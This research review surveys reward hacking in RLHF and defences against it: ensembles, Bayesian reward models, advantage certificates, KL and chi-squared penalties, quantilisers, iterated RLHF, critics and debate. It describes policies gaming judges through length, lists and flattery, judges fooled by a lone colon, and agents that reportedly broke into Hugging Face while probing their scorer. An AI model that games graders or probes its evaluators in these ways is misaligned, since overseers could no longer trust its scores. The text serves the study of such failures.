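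On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the smallest size, for example, accuracy on summaries averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each scored 16 summaries or chat replies, their top choices differed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run also overrated each other's top-scoring answers.

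An ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs therefore worked better. In one best-of-n test on summaries, its choices beat the starting policy's output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for the average single model. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports a similar effect outside reward modelling. Its 278 models differed only in their pretraining seeds and ended pretraining with nearly the same loss. After identical further training, their accuracy on unfamiliar cases ranged from 7% to 50%.

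Even the more varied ensembles failed to stop five reward hacks. In the chat data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source, although raters had preferred summaries that were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. A policy rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

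Eisenstein's team explain that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline answers but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when an answer is far from the training data, so that low variance looks like confidence. This may also explain why Coste's results were better. Random label flips cause errors that vary between training runs, which an ensemble can catch. Eisenstein's reward models learned from human labels, in which a slight preference for longer summaries biased every model in the same direction.

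Pretraining several language models is very expensive, so much of the later work made ensembles cheaper instead of more varied. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten final layers on one shared model, since ten separate copies would need about 90 gigabytes of storage. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three final layers on one model gave about the same gold scores as three separate models. Sharing one model saves computing, but the similar results may also mean that the three separate models differed little in how they scored responses.

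Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, go further and combine varied reward models into one. They copy parts of a language model into eight "experts", train them on human preferences so that different experts handle different inputs, and then average their weights. One expert is always active and makes up 75% of the average. In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, the gold score under an ordinary reward model rose early and then collapsed. Under the merged model, it still declined after peaking, but it peaked higher and finished well above the ordinary model's score. The versions that used four or six of the specialised experts at a time also generally beat ensembles of four models.

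### Building the score from fewer parts

Bayesian methods address the problem inside a single reward model by treating its internal quantities as uncertain. An ordinary reward model turns each answer into a long list of features and gives every feature a weight, including those that went with good answers only by accident. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the score as a sum of factors instead:

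score = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θₖΦₖ

Here θ ≥ 0 is how strongly an answer shows a factor, and Φ ≥ 0 is the weight of that factor across all answers. The model has a probability distribution over each θ and Φ, starting from a prior that favours values near zero. Training maximises the fit to the labels minus a penalty for moving away from the prior, so a factor keeps its weight only if it helps explain the labels.

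Suppose a short correct answer has 2 units of accuracy and 1 of length, while a long wrong answer has 1 of accuracy and 3 of length. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.6, the wrong answer scores higher, 2.8 to 2.6. If the prior shrinks the weight of length to 0.1, the correct answer scores higher, 2.1 to 1.3.

Duan's team tested this on a set of comparisons in which the worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted. An ordinary reward model chose the better answer only 33.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for the Bayesian one, although nothing in the Bayesian model's training identified length as a problem. The method also helped when data was scarce. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the Bayesian model trained on 1,000 comparisons matched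 an ordinary one trained on 20,000.

The prior can't distinguish a real reason for preferring an answer from a bias that raters share. If raters consistently favour long answers, length helps explain their choices and keeps its weight. The method therefore narrows the modelling gap more than the judgement gap.

The evidence that the Bayesian reward model prevents reward hacking in training is weaker than the evidence about length. In a best-of-n test, Duan and colleagues report that the ordinary model's choices diverged from the gold reward as KL increased, while the Bayesian model's did not. They also trained a Llama policy by reinforcement learning and had two experts compare its answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. The experts favoured the trained policy in 51% of their verdicts and the original in 31%. This shows that the training helped, but not that the Bayesian reward model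 was harder to exploit, because the comparison did not include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

Duan's team also report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points for two policies across eight benchmarks. The averages they give for the untrained policies don't match the eight listed scores. Recalculating from those scores gives gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points, and a single trivia test accounts for two-thirds of the larger gain. For the second policy, four of the five rival methods did slightly better on average than the team's own.

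A more targeted approach removes known biases after training. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a policy's answers before and after RLHF, work out a reward that would explain the change, and split that reward into features that people can inspect. They then collect examples of a known hack and look for features whose contribution to the reward in those examples is unusually large, by more than two standard deviations. Developers can retrain the policy on the reward without those features, or penalise them. Beigi and colleagues report that this reduced hacking and kept the policy's abilities within 3% of their original level. The method needs examples of the hack, so it can only repair faults that someone has already noticed.

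### Discounting signals that would easily reverse

Developers may have to use a reward model they can't retrain. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model as it is and change how much the policy learns from each score.

In the algorithm Ono's team use, the policy writes several answers to a question. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward model gets the size of an advantage wrong, the policy moves too far or not far enough. If it gets the sign wrong, the policy learns the opposite of what it should. The team therefore ask how much the reward model would have to change to reverse each sign.

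Changing every weight in the reward model would take too much computing, so they consider only the final layer, which multiplies an answer's features by a list of weights w. Let d be the difference between this answer's features and the group's average features. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The advantage is w·d, the sum of each weight times the matching difference.
2. If the weights change by a total distance of ε, the advantage changes by at most ε × |d|, where |d| is the length of d.
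3. The sign therefore can't reverse until ε reaches Δ = |advantage| / |d|.

This Δ is the certificate. Training then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the amount of error the developer wants to guard against.

Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.6, but the first is 2 away from the group's average features and the second is 12 away. Their certificates are 0.3 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 2/3 and −1, so the first answer's advantage shrinks to 0.4 and the second's becomes −0.6. Training then makes the second answer less likely, even though the reward model scored it above average.

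Like an ensemble, the certificate can detect shaky judgements, but it can't detect a mistake that the reward model makes firmly. In the formula, the advantage equals |w| × |d| × the cosine of the angle between w and d, so |d| cancels and Δ depends only on that angle. An answer therefore gets the largest possible certificate when it differs from the others in exactly the direction that the reward model favours. If that direction is mostly length, an answer that is merely longer looks very reliable.

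The table shows how often the gold judge preferred the trained policy's output to a reference answer, in four of the six settings that Ono's team tested.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble of three | Best other defence | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
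| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |

The certificate came first in five of the six settings, though sometimes narrowly, and added almost no computing time. It helped most when the reward model was small or had little training data. In the Pythia summary task, the gold score under ordinary training peaked at about 100 nats, and that peak was lower than the final score with the certificate, so the method raised the peak rather than only delaying it.

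It still needed a KL penalty, because with a very small one the gold score collapsed under both methods. Ono and colleagues also chose the settings for every method using the gold judge's verdicts. Developers who train on human preferences have no such judge, so they might choose worse settings and get smaller gains.

### Training on deliberate attacks

Adversarial training looks for a reward model's mistakes before a policy can exploit them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) automate the search by using reinforcement learning to train an attacker that writes strange, poor answers the reward model scores highly. They then add these answers to the reward model's training data. They report that the hardened reward models made RLHF more stable.

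This goes beyond ensembles because the search can reach answers that ordinary preference data would never contain. But something has to recognise that a highly scored answer is bad. If another reward model does this, any mistake that the two models share stays hidden. If people do it, each attack takes up their time and may fool them too. A policy that is more capable than the attacker, or that trains for longer, may also find mistakes in the hardened model that the attacker missed.

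### Judges that reason or follow rubrics

Reasoning doesn't reliably make a judge last longer under optimisation. In the creative-writing experiments by Raychev's team, quality fell further from its peak under the reasoning judges, even though a judge that can reason about an answer should be harder to exploit than one that reacts to its length or tone.

Judges can also fail on very simple inputs. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found that language models checking replies against a known solution often accepted replies that contained no answer, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:". A judge trained on similar empty replies, labelled as wrong, resisted these tricks much better, but as with adversarial training, someone had to find the tricks first.

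Rubrics limit the damage because once an answer has earned every point, making it longer or more flattering brings no further reward. They can also make lucky passes rare. If a judge wrongly ticks each of ten items 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a worthless answer gets full marks about once in ten trillion attempts. But a phrase that makes the judge tick every item defeats all ten checks at once, just as a shared mistake defeats an ensemble.

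The list also can't cover everything. Wang and colleagues include rubric grading among the evaluators whose blind spots a policy can exploit. They argue that any simplified score treats some very different answers as equal, so a sound proof and an invented argument might get the same mark. If a rubric gives a medical answer marks for naming the right drug, mentioning side effects and advising a visit to a doctor, an answer can do all three and still recommend ten times the right dose. An item about the dose would fix that case, but only if the designer thinks to add it.

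### Does a good test score predict a robust judge?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, but this accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model will score the unusual answers that optimisation finds.

Suppose one judge gets 10% of comparisons wrong at random, while another gets only 2% wrong, but always because it favours answers that contain a certain phrase. The second judge has the better test score, but a policy trained on it can learn to put the phrase in every answer. The first judge's random mistakes give a policy much less to exploit.

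Several experiments are consistent with this. Eisenstein's 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy but favoured different answers under optimisation. Fu and Xue compared merged and unmerged versions of their six-expert model. The merged version was more accurate on all three test sets, but during reinforcement learning the gold score peaked and then fell with the merged version, while it generally kept rising with the unmerged one.

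Test scores are still useful. Malik and colleagues found that scores on *RewardBench 2* (2026), a harder successor to RewardBench, correlated closely with how well a reward model worked in best-of-n. Good scores were a less reliable guide to performance in reinforcement learning, where reward models built on a different base model from the policy could do badly. This makes sense because best-of-n stays closer to the starting policy, whose answers are more like those in a fixed test.

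A better test would apply the optimisation pressure that the reward model will face. Developers could train a small policy against each candidate reward model and ask people to judge the policy's answers at several stages of training. This costs more than running a benchmark, and a stronger policy might still exploit errors in the reward model that the small one did not.

### Optimisers that adapt to the defence

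The tests of ensembles, the Bayesian model and the certificate all used ordinary best-of-n or standard reinforcement learning, and the policies in the main tests had at most about 8 billion parameters. Both methods put pressure on the repaired score, so they can find some of its faults, but the researchers didn't design them to get around the repair. Adversarial training comes closest to testing that, because its attacker looks specifically for the reward model's mistakes.

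The design of each repair suggests how such an optimiser might exploit it. A variance penalty gives an advantage to answers on which the ensemble agrees, including those that every member overrates. The certificate gives most influence to answers that differ from the rest in the direction the reward model favours. In the Bayesian model, a policy could concentrate on the few factors that still carry weight. Standard training may drift towards these answers by chance, but a policy that knew how the defence worked could aim for them from the start.

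The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were already trying to learn how their scorer worked. Duan's team acknowledge that open-ended training may produce more adaptive reward hacking than their tests did. They leave settings with many turns, tools and long tasks to future work.

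## Does limiting the optimiser make an imperfect judge safe enough?

A hardened reward model still has faults, and a strong enough optimiser may find them. Developers can instead accept the faults and limit how strongly training optimises the score. Ordinary RLHF already does this roughly through its KL penalty.

### What the usual penalty buys

Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty makes an imperfect judge safer by varying the penalty's strength, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than those trained without the penalty, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so a developer could have reached the same gold score by training without it and stopping sooner.

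Gao's team warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Their reinforcement learning algorithm also discourages large changes from one update to the next, and they don't know why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

Stopping early works only if someone knows when true quality peaks, and finding that peak takes fresh human judgements. A KL budget that suited one reward model may not suit the next. KL can also understate important changes. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" points out that a very small but well-targeted change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

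### Cheating on a tiny budget

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and proves that how bad the outcome can get depends on how often the starting policy's answers have enormous errors. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as 1/x³ does. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as in a normal distribution.

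When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward within any KL limit above zero. It does this by copying the starting policy almost all the time and very occasionally giving an answer with an extremely high score. Suppose a new policy scores above t with probability 10/t. Those answers alone contribute at least 10 to its average score. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, and when its scores are standard normal.

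| Score threshold (t) | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL, heavy-tailed scores (nats) | KL, normal scores (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 50,000 |

When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score by occasionally producing outputs with extreme scores, and this requires less KL divergence as those outputs become rarer and more extreme. The reverse is true when scores are normally distributed. Raising the average of a standard normal score by 10 takes at least 50 nats, and shifting the whole distribution achieves that minimum.

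In the last row, the new policy gives the starting policy's usual answers 99.9% of the time, so its typical quality has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, then as the KL shrinks towards zero, average quality ends up no higher than it began. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means only that optimisation brings no improvement. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

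The theorem proves that such cheating policies exist, but training may not find them. In the last row, the starting policy would produce a suitable answer about once in a trillion attempts, so ordinary trial and error would be very unlikely to find one. Kwa's team think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing. They are more worried about developers who hold KL at a fixed target. A policy that already cheats occasionally could then cheat more extremely and still meet the target by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

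### What real reward models look like

Kwa's team looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and they also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores for the random strings and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous.

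Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average, but the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by only 0.026 points, while its KL divergence from the Llama model would be 13.35 nats, which is very large for so small a gain. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out one that would raise the score more for the same divergence.

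A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but this can do harm where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent. If its reward stops falling once losses reach some limit, it has no reason to avoid a loss ten times larger than that limit.

Over-optimisation happens even though these measurements suggest that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa's team think this is because real errors depend on quality. In their example, quality is normally distributed, and the judge is perfectly accurate about very good and very bad answers but noisy about those within 1 standard deviation of the average. The judge is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed. But if the noise has twice the spread of quality, nearly all the very highest scores go to middling answers that the noise happens to favour, so even extreme selection can't raise average quality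 by more than 1 standard deviation. They conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

### A penalty that notices rare answers

The cheat in the table works because it adds so little to the KL. Each answer has a ratio of its new probability to its starting probability, and KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's answers. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of the ratio itself, minus 1. If an answer becomes ten million times more likely, it enters the KL average as about 16 and the χ² average as ten million. From the first row of the table to the last, the KL of the heavy-tailed cheat falls from 1.06 to 0.02, while its χ² rises from about 10,000 to about a million.

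Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² to prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and measure both rewards in standard deviations of that behaviour. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The part of the proxy that true reward doesn't explain has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A standard inequality shows that a policy at a given χ² can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation. The unexplained part can therefore add at most √(χ²(1 − r²)) to the proxy's average, and any gain beyond that must come from true reward.

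For example, let r be 0.8 and χ² be 1. If the proxy has risen by 0.9, true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.4. If the proxy has risen by only 0.5, the bound is negative, so improvement isn't guaranteed. The theorem therefore lets a developer check whether a policy has got worse, but it doesn't guarantee that training will help. The check requires an estimate of r, which developers could get by having trusted people judge a sample of the starting policy's ordinary outputs. This is much easier than judging strange outputs, but it doesn't help with faults that the trusted people also miss.

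The correlation also determines how strong the penalty should be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.8 makes that factor 0.6, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it 0.14.

### Penalising where the agent ends up

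The second change Laidlaw's team make is to what the penalty compares, which matters for agents that take many steps. The usual penalty compares the choices that two policies make in each situation, while theirs also takes into account how often the policies reach each situation. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they can differ greatly for a system that doses insulin. Slightly smaller doses at every step each look harmless, but together they can cause dangerous blood sugar levels.

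They tested these penalties in simulations with flawed proxies. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and a policy trained without a penalty made self-driving cars block the slip roads so that traffic already on the motorway moved faster. The lockdown proxy left out the political damage from some decisions, and the insulin proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and insulin.

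| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on situations and choices | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Each penalty prevented the collapse in all four tasks. Switching from KL to χ² made less difference than the theory might suggest. In the chatbot task, the χ² policy was ahead by 0.13, while the KL runs varied by about 0.27. In the insulin task, the policy trained with KL applied to situations and choices together scored −48.9, nearly as good as χ², so most of the improvement came from changing what the penalty compares. For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer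 can't normally see.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply χ² regularisation to DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. They change one line of the algorithm, replacing its logarithm with a function that grows faster for answers that have become much more likely. They prove that, given enough comparisons, the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, a guarantee that ordinary DPO lacks.

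### More samples without more pressure

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, the number of answers sampled. Raising it makes the batch more likely to contain an excellent answer, but also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good policy. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and another grows with √n. The ideal n balances these two effects, but it may differ from question to question, and developers may have no way to find it.

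Their alternative separates the two jobs. It aims for the distribution

new probability = starting probability × max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β sets how cautious the method is and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the best policy under a χ² penalty. Under a KL penalty, the multiplier would be proportional to exp(score/τ) instead.

Suppose that ordinary answers score 0 and that one answer in a million wrongly scores 10. With τ = 0.5, the KL formula multiplies the odds of the overrated answer by 485 million, and the policy gives it 99.8% of the time. With β = 0.5, the χ² formula makes it 21 times as likely, so the policy gives it 21 times in a million. Best-of-n with a million samples would return it 63% of the time.

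The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of answers and use their scores to work out λ.
2. Go through the answers one at a time and accept each with a probability proportional to its multiplier.
3. Return the first answer accepted.

Extra samples bring the result closer to the target distribution but not past it. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β, quality can't fall below a certain level however many samples the method draws. Quality can still drop somewhat if it started above that level.

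They tested this with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school mathematics problems, drawing up to 8,192 answers to each. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting policy, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant, and the cautious method had an advantage because its results used the best β for each test. The method seems to protect against a bad reward model while giving up little accuracy with a good one, but it doesn't make a bad reward model useful.

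### Choosing from the top of a trusted list

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, proposed in 2016, needs a base distribution of plans that people already trust, such as those competent employees would suggest. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, rather than choosing the highest-scoring one.

With q = 0.01, the quantiliser never makes a plan more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 100 times the base distribution's, whatever the scores are. If one employee plan in a million would cause a disaster, the quantiliser has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a disastrous plan, even if the judge gives every such plan the highest score. This limit holds even if no one knows which plans are disastrous or why the judge rates them highly.

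Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee. A harmful answer can be chosen only if it is in the batch, so best-of-100 can't make it more than 100 times as likely either. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who use small batches, but with 60,000 samples the guarantee is 600 times weaker.

The bound applies to a single decision. A quantiliser that makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. The bound also gets weaker if developers train a new policy to imitate the chosen plans and then use it as the next base distribution. After three such rounds at q = 0.01, a harmful plan could be a million times as likely as under the original base distribution.

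Turner and Baker ask where the base distribution and the threshold would come from. They doubt that any threshold works if the base distribution gives every possible plan the same probability. In the earlier example, 100,000 of the 10³⁰ plans fool the grader. The top 1% contains 10²⁸ plans, so the quantiliser would almost never choose one that fools the grader. But most of the top 1% would also be useless, because the plans are random sequences of actions. If useful plans are so rare that q has to be 10⁻²⁴, the top group contains only a million plans, and up to 10% of them fool the grader.

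A base distribution of human plans avoids this problem because people's plans are mostly sensible. But someone still has to show that the distribution is safe for the task. Employees' plans are safe partly because employees carry them out slowly and notice when something goes wrong, and an AI system that executes the same plans a thousand times faster may lose that protection. A language model trained to imitate people also does so imperfectly, especially in unfamiliar situations.

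A quantiliser picks at random from the plans that score above a threshold, and a smaller q means a higher threshold. Kwa's team prove that if errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavy tails, the expected quality of the chosen plan returns to the base distribution's average as the threshold rises. Making q smaller weakens the guarantee against harm, and may eventually stop improving the plans as well.

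### Some pressure can beat none

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law (Theorem 3). For any amount of information about human preferences, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount, and a limited level of optimisation pressure at which an agent pursuing the proxy does better than the best policy chosen without any information about those preferences.

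The agent in the theorem starts from a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or people's preferences. A KL penalty keeps it near that choice. The theorem's one condition is that some of these policies may turn out to be better than others.

Suppose there are two such policies, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and a proxy that favours the better one 60% of the time. A random choice is worth 0.5 on average. If the agent picks the favoured policy 55% of the time, its average is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.51, so a weak hint about preferences produces a small improvement. Under full pressure, the agent would always pick the favoured policy and average 0.6. But a capable agent with a huge range of policies could use the same pressure to find one that the proxy badly overrates.

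The theorem proves that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but it gives no method for finding them. It also doesn't guarantee that a developer's existing proxy is suitable, and the improvement could be too small to matter. To find the right pressure by experiment, a developer would have to measure true quality while increasing the pressure, and might recognise the limit only after passing it.

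### What the limits give up

All of these methods limit how often they choose rare answers, and they can't distinguish a brilliant rare answer from an overrated one. In the example with scores of 0 and 10, the χ² formula would choose the unusual answer only 21 times in a million even if it truly deserved its 10. If human Go players would play a particular brilliant move once in 10,000 games, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 that learned from them would play it at most once in 100.

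Laidlaw's simulations give a rough idea of how much improvement we lose by limiting the optimiser. The χ² penalty on situations and choices achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic task, and 86% in the insulin task. In the lockdown task it achieved only 11%, and even the best penalty tested there achieved only 21%. The loss is larger when a good policy differs more from the starting one.

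Marklund's team point out that superintelligent systems are promising because they could do things that people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. A system restricted to slightly better versions of what people already do is much less likely to find a cure. Developers under competitive pressure would also be tempted to loosen the limit, and each loosening might look harmless until the judge failed. Limits are therefore easiest to justify for tasks such as ordinary conversation, where the starting policy is already good and one bad answer does little damage.

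Huang and colleagues prove that no method using the same scores can avoid this loss in general. Let ε be the judge's typical error on the starting policy's answers, and suppose the ideal policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gives with probability p. In the worst case, any method that relies on this judge falls short of the ideal by at least ε/(4√p). If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p is one in 10,000, the shortfall is at least 0.25. If the ideal answer were 100 times rarer, the judge's typical error would have to be ten times smaller to keep this bound the same.

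## Can the judge be kept ahead of the optimiser?

Limiting the optimiser prevents its best outputs as well as its worst. The alternative is to improve the judge as the policy improves. The theorems about fixed proxies don't rule this out.

### Fresh comparisons in every round

The simplest way to update a judge is to keep collecting human judgements of the current policy's answers. In each round of this method, often called online or iterated RLHF, people compare answers from the newest policy, and developers retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), developers have used this method for Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models.

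Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. Suppose developers train the policy over a total distance d (the square root of the KL divergence), but split it into k equal rounds with a new reward model in each. One round gains (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)). Adding up k of them gives

gold gain = d × (a − b × log d) + b × d × log k.

The first part is what a single long round would achieve, so repetition adds b × d × log k. With the invented values from earlier, a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round has lost all its gain when d reaches 7.39, or 55 nats. Covering the same distance in four rounds gains 0.5 × 7.39 × 1.39, or about 5.1, compared with 1.36 for a single round stopped at its peak.

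This estimate assumes that distances from successive rounds add up and that a and b stay the same, neither of which Gao's team tested. If a and b stay the same, the fourth round is as productive as the first, which seems unlikely once a policy has made the easy improvements. The formula also implies that dividing the same distance into ever more rounds would bring unlimited gains. This is an artefact of its infinite slope at zero, and Gao's team say the result can hold only up to some number of rounds. Even within that range, repetition does not reduce the ordinary noise that makes a proxy exaggerate improvements from the start.

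### What four rounds achieved

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the process for four rounds. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance, as long as the team restarted the policy from its original state in every round. Keeping all the old comparisons worked best, but training the reward model on only the newest ones also helped considerably, even though it then had no more data than in the first round. The improvement therefore came partly from comparing the policy's current outputs,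 and not only from having more data.

The improvement mostly levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every setting the team chose. These runs don't test Gao's formula directly, because each restart repeats the earlier optimisation. The runs that continued from the previous policy are closer to what the formula describes, and they did worse. In one version, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Training with a better judge didn't repair the damage from optimising against the earlier one. Gao's calculation avoids this problem by keeping every round short, whereas Wolf's team trained for 6,000 steps per round.

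All of this concerns the modelling gap, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Real raters make the same systematic mistakes in every round. If they like flattery, fresh comparisons of flattering answers will train the next reward model to reward it too. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy and evaluator may then settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

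### Giving the rater AI help

Narrowing the judgement gap takes better raters, and several proposals try to improve them with AI. The most direct is a critic that points out flaws. OpenAI built one in 2024, called CriticGPT, to help people review code:

1. People insert a bug into a program and write down what they did.
2. The critic writes comments on the program.
3. Other people compare the comments, and developers train the critic on their preferences.
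4. Reviewers see the critic's comments when they judge new programs.

OpenAI reported that reviewers usually did better with the critic than without it, but the critic also flagged bugs that didn't exist. Because its training also relies on human approval, it can learn to raise convincing false alarms.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the idea repeatedly, to harder and harder tasks. Developers train assistants on small tasks that people can judge unaided, such as finding the passage of a book that bears on a question. People then use those assistants to judge a harder task, such as answering questions about the whole book. Developers train the next system on these assisted judgements, and that system helps people judge a harder task still. A reliable assistant might have found the lines that the hurried raters in Wen's experiment missed.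 But a fault in an early assistant affects every judgement that relies on it. Gao's team describe ordinary RLHF as a first step towards this method, and note that it has theoretical limitations of its own.

In debate, also from 2018, the help comes from two systems with opposing interests. A typical version runs as follows:

1. Two debaters receive a question and opposite answers to defend.
2. They take turns to argue, each seeing everything that the other has said.
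3. After a few rounds, a judge reads the transcript and picks a winner.
4. The winner gets the reward.

The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a false argument, because the other debater earns a reward for pointing it out.

### Is checking easier than producing?

All three proposals assume that judging work takes less ability than producing it. This is often true. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 works.

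Developers could try to keep the grader ahead of the actor by making both more intelligent together. Turner and Baker replied to this suggestion that judging output is no longer easier than producing it when the actor knows how the grader works and designs its output to exploit that. They see no reason why the contest would become fairer as both grow more capable.

Their reply applies to the multiplication example because no wrong pair of factors will ever pass the check, however long someone searches for one. But a person with three minutes to judge a persuasive essay will accept some wrong answers, and a strong producer can look for them. The relevant comparison is therefore between finding a good answer and rejecting the most misleading bad one, which may be much harder than recognising an ordinary mistake.

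Debate is a partial answer, because it uses a second optimiser to expose any trick the first one finds. A trick then succeeds only if the opponent can't explain it to the judge in time. This protection fails if the debaters cooperate to deceive the judge, if the trick impairs the judge so badly that explanations no longer help, or if some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

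### Errors that neither side can find

An honest opponent can lose even when the judge is competent. In recursive debate, one debater supports a claim by splitting it into smaller claims, the other challenges one of them, and the process repeats until the judge can check what remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which exactly one of the smaller claims is false but neither debater can feasibly find it.

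In the standard example, a dishonest debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater splits the range of possible factors into 1,000 parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no factor. The opponent can know from a quick mathematical test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't locate a factor, and finding one could take longer than anyone has. If the opponent challenges a part at random, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the challenged claim is true, in which case the dishonest debater wins.

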